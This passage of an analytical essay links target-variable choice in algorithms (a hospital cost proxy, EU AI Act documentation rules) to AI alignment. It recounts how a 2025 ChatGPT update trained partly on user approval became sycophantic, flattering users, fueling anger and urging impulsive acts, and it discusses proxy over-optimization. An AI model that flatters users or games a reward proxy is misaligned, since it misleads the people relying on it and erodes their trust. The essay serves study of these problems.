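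(1/n) Σᵢ max over α, α′ of 1[Topᵢ(α) ≠ Topᵢ(α′)],

where Topᵢ(α) is 1 if person i gets a place under weights α and 0 if not. The term for each person is therefore 1 if any two sets of weights lead to different decisions about them. In the example, both patients' outcomes depend on the weights, so the ambiguity is 100%. Now add patient C, who scores 0.1 on cost and 0.2 on illness. C never gets the place, so the ambiguity falls to two-thirds. If the hospital opens a second place, A and B both get in whatever the weights are, and the ambiguity is zero. The choice of target matters for individual patients only because there are too few places.

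Watson-Daniels and colleagues applied this to the synthetic copy of the hospital data, using the three targets from the original study. They first searched for the weights that would put the most Black patients in the top 3%. These were 5% on total cost, 0% on avoidable cost and 95% on chronic conditions. The resulting group still accounted for a reasonable share of each outcome. The search uses race to choose a model, but not as an input to the model. Black and colleagues argue that comparing models by race in this way attracts less legal scrutiny in the United States than training a model under a racial constraint, but a search for the highest possible Black share may attract more scrutiny than other comparisons.

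They then compared two sources of disagreement, using a subset of the synthetic data. When they kept one target and considered all models that predicted it almost as well as the best one, the ambiguity was slightly above 2% for total cost and just above 1% for chronic conditions. When they varied the weights on the three targets, it was nearly 5%. The comparison is rough because the single-target formula divides by the number of places, while the multi-target formula divides by the number of people in the sample. Still, it suggests that the choice of target may matter more than the choice among models that predict it about equally well.

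Many decisions didn't depend on the weights. When Watson-Daniels and colleagues selected the top 10% of patients, more than half of those chosen were the same under every possible weighting. They call such cases stable points and regard this stability as a strong justification for the decision. But that justification depends on which targets are included. If all three targets undercount the same illness, a patient who has it could be wrongly excluded under every weighting.

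In another experiment, they altered the data further to find out when weighting helps. They made a protected group mostly middle-aged and used one target that favored young patients and another that, in some versions, favored old ones. In those versions, neither model alone found many members of the group, but a weighted average did. The gain depends on how the targets relate to the group, so it may be smaller or absent in other data.

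### Putting the reasons in writing

A patient who would have had a place under a slightly different weighting can fairly ask why the hospital chose the one it did. One remedy is to make developers write down their reasons, and the European Union's AI Act will require this for systems it classes as high-risk. Under paragraph 2(d) of the current rules on data, as given on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, developers' data practices must cover their assumptions, in particular about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". The developers of the care-management algorithm would have to state their assumption that medical spending represents medical need.

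Annex IV of the Act lists what the technical documentation must contain. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, which gives the wording from before the Act's July 2026 amendment, this includes the main design choices, with their "rationale and assumptions", and "what the system is designed to optimise for". A developer would have to write that the system predicts cost and explain why. But neither provision requires the developer to try other targets or defend the program's purpose. Article 10 separately requires an examination for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, which might prompt the developer to compare targets.

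The duties will not reach every hospital. The high-risk list on artificialintelligenceact.eu covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including health care. A private hospital choosing patients for its own program could fall outside that entry. The list also covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, so a European company that tried to do what CarCorp did would probably have to comply.

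The duties also do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for the listed uses on August 2, 2026, but the amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028.

Documentation alone might not have exposed the problem with cost, because "sicker patients cost more" is true on average and would have looked like a good rationale. Written reasons can also misrepresent how a choice was made, as most participants' explanations did in the farming-cooperative experiment. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing scores with diagnoses and laboratory results, which a developer could do before selling the product. Requiring developers to test the target against an independent measure of the goal would therefore have been more useful here than requiring them to explain it.

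## A chat assistant trained on user approval: the same question in AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, have long worried about proxies too. Many of the systems they study act or converse rather than score applicants or patients. Developers often train such a system with a reward signal, a score that training pushes the system to increase. Choosing this signal is much like choosing a target variable. In April 2025, OpenAI changed the reward signals for its assistant ChatGPT and withdrew the updated version within days.

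### An update that tested well

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The model first learned from examples of ideal responses, written by people or by other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model answered prompts, several reward signals rated the answers, and training made highly rated answers more likely. Staff choosing the signals considered whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked them, and whether they followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. They also had to decide how much weight to give each signal.

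For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. In OpenAI's early assessment, the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and the ratings probably made the shift toward flattery larger.

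Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval gets 30% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.71 to 0.69. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI didn't give the real weights. The update also changed the handling of memory and fresher data, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed to the problem.

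The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of test data, generally looked good, but none of those used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the good results with users, and later called this the wrong decision.

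The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

In Passi and Barocas's terms, helpfulness was the goal and approval was one of its proxies. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's earlier account, describes the goal as helping users "explore ideas, make decisions, or envision possibilities". The A/B test was a poor check on the proxy because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which mostly measure approval too. Passi and Barocas warn of the same problem in supervised learning, where test labels usually share the flaws of the training labels. The expert testers' judgments came closest to an independent measurement, but OpenAI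 gave their unease less weight than the quantitative results. Neither OpenAI account discusses problem formulation, so the parallel is an inference from the facts they report.

One of OpenAI's first remedies was to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This may catch flattery that users tire of, but it still measures approval, and someone whose bad decision the assistant endorsed may stay satisfied for years. OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases based on testers' judgments even when A/B results look good. These changes address the weakness in the checks more directly.

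### Why a small gap can grow

Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days. Alignment researchers worry more about a system becoming much better at pursuing a flawed proxy. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) showed that, under certain conditions, this leads to bad outcomes whenever the proxy omits something people value, whatever else it includes.

In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and always wants more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one feature eventually means less of another. The person gives a system a proxy reward that counts only some of the features. The system keeps raising the proxy toward the highest value the resources allow, and has no other connection to what the person wants.

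Write s for the state of the world, U(s) for its true value to the person, and C(s) ≤ 0 for the resource limit. The theorem requires that, for every level u, the set of states with

C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u

is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, a big enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. If this holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any u, however low, optimization eventually drives the true value to u or below, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough. If the condition fails, some incomplete proxy escapes this fate.

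For example, a chat assistant might divide 10 units of effort between pleasing the user (a) and correcting them (c). The true value is ln a + ln c, but the proxy measures only a.

| a | c | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Up to a = 5, the proxy and the true value rise together, so anyone who tested the system in that range would conclude that the proxy works. Beyond that point, increasing a lowers the true value. Between the last two rows, a rises by less than 1% and the true value falls by 2.29.

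The true value falls without limit because ln c does as c approaches zero. If c could not go below 1, the true value would never drop below its starting value of 2.20. Likewise, the theorem doesn't cover a person whose losses have a worst possible level. That level could still be terrible, but the "arbitrarily low" result follows from the assumptions about value as well as from the incomplete proxy.

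Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a service that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They include only the first two in the proxy, partly because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, much as the employer chose sales figures for convenience. Total value rises at first and then falls, whichever two features the proxy includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell connect this result to research on the shallow measurement of complex values, citing Jacobs and Wallach among others.

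It also offers two remedies. One is to stop the system from changing the omitted features. With c fixed at 5, the system can raise a only to 5, which is the best division of the budget. The other is to keep revising the proxy. An extra unit of budget adds about 1/a to the true value if it goes to a and 1/c if it goes to c, so the person should reward a while a is below 5 and switch to rewarding c if a goes above 5. Revision works only if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. OpenAI reacted within days, but by its own figure 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

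### Where the two arguments part

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result concerns how strong optimization affects a gap between proxy and goal. The problem Passi and Barocas describe can arise without strong optimization. A credit score cut-off of 500 would have excluded people from CarCorp's leads from the first day it was used, even if a clerk had applied it by hand.

This affects which remedies make sense. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among works that discuss limiting a system's optimization power to reduce the risks of flawed rewards. In the budget example, stopping early would preserve c. But a hospital that predicted cost less accurately would still rank patients by cost.

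Reinforcement learning pushed the model toward approval in the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI blames the new mix of signals and doesn't mention longer or stronger training. The episode is therefore good evidence that the choice of reward matters, but weak evidence that losses grow without limit.

A deeper disagreement is about the goal itself. In the budget example, the true value is ln a + ln c throughout, and the only problem is that the proxy omits half of it. Alignment research often starts from a similar picture. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the "true objective" and the proxy that a system learns from. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a common assumption behind training on human feedback, that people have a fixed probability of preferring one response to another. Under this assumption, disagreement between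 raters is noise that enough ratings will average out.

Passi and Barocas hold that a goal takes shape as people translate it into something measurable. At CarCorp, the meaning of lead quality shifted with each new proxy, and they conclude that quality was "not a preexisting variable waiting to be measured". The aim remained recognizably to improve leads, but what counted as an improvement changed in practice. They don't claim that the company ended up with a completely different objective.

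OpenAI's experience partly fits this description. The company says that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier and hadn't made a primary focus. Helping with coding questions doesn't require choosing between comforting someone and contradicting them, but once people ask about their marriages, someone has to decide what counts as help.

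Some alignment researchers also reject the idea of a fixed goal. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses the term "performative target shift" for cases in which an AI system's actions change the preferences by which people later judge it. For instance, years of using agreeable assistants might lead people to expect agreement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some training ratings express no real attitude, and that people make up others on the spot, depending on which considerations come to mind. It accepts that genuine preferences also exist, and suggests looking for answers that stay the same over time and when the question is reworded.

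Recent work comes close to treating reward design as problem formulation. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) sets out a procedure that begins with a task described in ordinary language. For a self-driving car, the designer might list "avoid traffic" and "drive smoothly". Asking why each matters leads to more basic objectives, such as saving time and sparing passengers discomfort. The designer then finds a measurable stand-in for each, perhaps trip duration and a passenger satisfaction score, and sets the weights by asking someone to compare hypothetical trips. If an objective has no measurable stand-in, Shi and Knox suggest that the designer consider redefining it. CarCorp did this when the dealers' records were missing, but here it is part of the recommended method.

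The sources make few direct connections between research on problem formulation and research on AI alignment. Passi and Barocas cite no alignment research. Zhang and Coston cite them in a study of predictors written by language models, and observe that people who evaluate language models face the same question of whether a measured outcome represents what anyone cares about. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) also cites them in discussing prediction systems. Applying Passi and Barocas's argument to reward signals is mostly an extension of what they wrote.

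### Treating the stated goal as evidence

An alignment researcher could reply that a system shouldn't take its reward literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* that a robot should treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted.

Their example is Alice, an engineer who builds a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. She tests it on dirt and grass, and it never occurs to her to mention lava. Let w̃ be the reward she wrote and w* the reward she really has in mind. The robot assumes that

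P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · V(w̃, w*)),

where V is how well a robot following w̃ would do in Alice's test environment, judged by w*. The number β expresses how good the robot takes her to be at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w*:

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w*) · P(w*).

Her tests contained no lava, so "lava is harmless" and "lava is ruinous" fit what she wrote equally well, and the robot stays unsure. Suppose it must choose between a short route over lava and a long one over dirt. The long route is worth 8 either way, while the short one is worth 10 if lava is harmless and −90 if it is ruinous. A cautious robot compares the worst cases and takes the long route.

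In simulations, robots that reasoned this way avoided lava much more often than robots that took the reward literally. They did so even when they had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector, though they did worse when Alice's reward depended on a program that sorted terrain into known types. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that such a robot will also avoid good surprises, like a giant pot of gold. The method also fails if the robot's list of possible rewards contains nothing close to the true one.

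People seem to be bad at stating what they want, even in simple matters. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked 267 people to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then to write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. An agent given only their past choices predicted 74% of their choices in 13 new pairs, compared with 71% for an agent given only their instructions. With just two past choices, an agent could predict as well as it could with the instructions.

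The experiment doesn't show that behavior is always the better guide. Ellis and Huang wanted to predict choices, so past choices were the natural evidence, but OpenAI wanted to help people, and a thumbs-up shows only that someone liked an answer. To infer helpfulness from ratings, a system would need an assumption about how often people approve of unhelpful flattery. Someone has to supply that assumption, which brings back the problem of choosing a proxy.

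Inverse reward design also assumes that Alice has a true reward in mind. A follow-up paper, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), states the assumption that the designer knows this reward "implicitly". That is plausible for lava, since Alice would object at once if someone mentioned it, but less so for CarCorp, whose staff disagreed about what made a lead good. A system that treated the cut-off at 500 as evidence could give each of their opinions a probability, but there might be no single answer to infer.

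The method would still have some use, because a system that is unsure of the goal can ask about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be important. People who have already settled on a goal can report it, but otherwise the question makes them decide, and their decision may depend on how the system phrased the question and whom it asked.

### Whose goal the system serves

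Alice works alone, so nobody disputes that the robot should do what she wants. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) point out in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that technical alignment researchers tend to imagine one person and one system, and try to make the system match that person's instructions, intentions or preferences, all of which can be misinformed, irrational or unethical. A chat assistant that encourages an angry user to confront a neighbor may match the user's preferences perfectly even though the neighbor had no say in what it should do.

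Gabriel and Ghazavi connect fairness to alignment by describing biased algorithms in health care and criminal justice as cases of "social value misalignment". They also note that learning values from human behavior doesn't avoid the questions that fairness researchers ask, such as which data to use and how to justify the choice. They propose that systems should follow principles that the people affected widely endorse.

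But wide endorsement can also mislead. Gabriel and Ghazavi discuss the Moral Machine experiment, which asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. In poorer countries, respondents tended to give more weight to the lives of higher-status people. Gabriel and Ghazavi regard such views as hard to justify, so they must mean more by agreement on principles than the results of an opinion survey. Otherwise, their proposal would repeat the mistake of treating approval as the goal.

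Many researchers don't state whose values they mean. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) examined 281 papers on aligning language technology with social values and found that they often failed to specify the values at stake or confused them with the desired behavior. The papers also frequently left unclear which population they meant.

The economist Maximilian Kasy thinks that talk of misspecified objectives hides the real conflict. In *The Means of Prediction*, Kasy (2025) argues that when AI causes harm, the algorithm has usually done what its owners wanted. A social media feed that promotes outrage brings in advertising money, and a hiring algorithm that screens out likely parents may raise profits. For Kasy, the central question is who gets to pick the objective. At present, the people who control the data, computers, expertise and energy needed to build AI pick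 it, and he wants the people affected to share that control. In a review of the book, Autor (2026) quotes a passage that is close to Passi and Barocas's argument: "most social problems are inherent to the decision problem being solved".

Kasy's argument fits some cases better than others. A hospital that predicted total cost was using a poor target even for saving money, so better engineering would have helped both the hospital and its sickest patients. The GPT-4o update is harder to classify. OpenAI describes it as a mistake, and the quick withdrawal supports that. But a company also gains when users like its product, and it may withdraw an embarrassing update to protect its business. The two accounts don't show which motive mattered more.

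OpenAI's staff chose the signals, weighed the test results and ordered the withdrawal, while users contributed clicks and complaints. The company said it would let users choose among several default personalities and explore "broader, democratic feedback". Autor reports that Kasy wants more than consultation and suggests, for example, temporary assemblies of randomly selected citizens.

Such an assembly would find it difficult to specify a chat assistant's objective. Tao (2026), in *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, notes that Kasy's focus on predictive AI leaves questions about generative systems open. A hospital's target fits in one sentence that citizens can debate, but ChatGPT's training combined many signals, and a moderate change in their weights may be enough to turn frank answers into flattering ones. If the assembly voted for "helpfulness" and left the signals and weights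 to engineers, the engineers would still make many of the decisions that worry Passi and Barocas.
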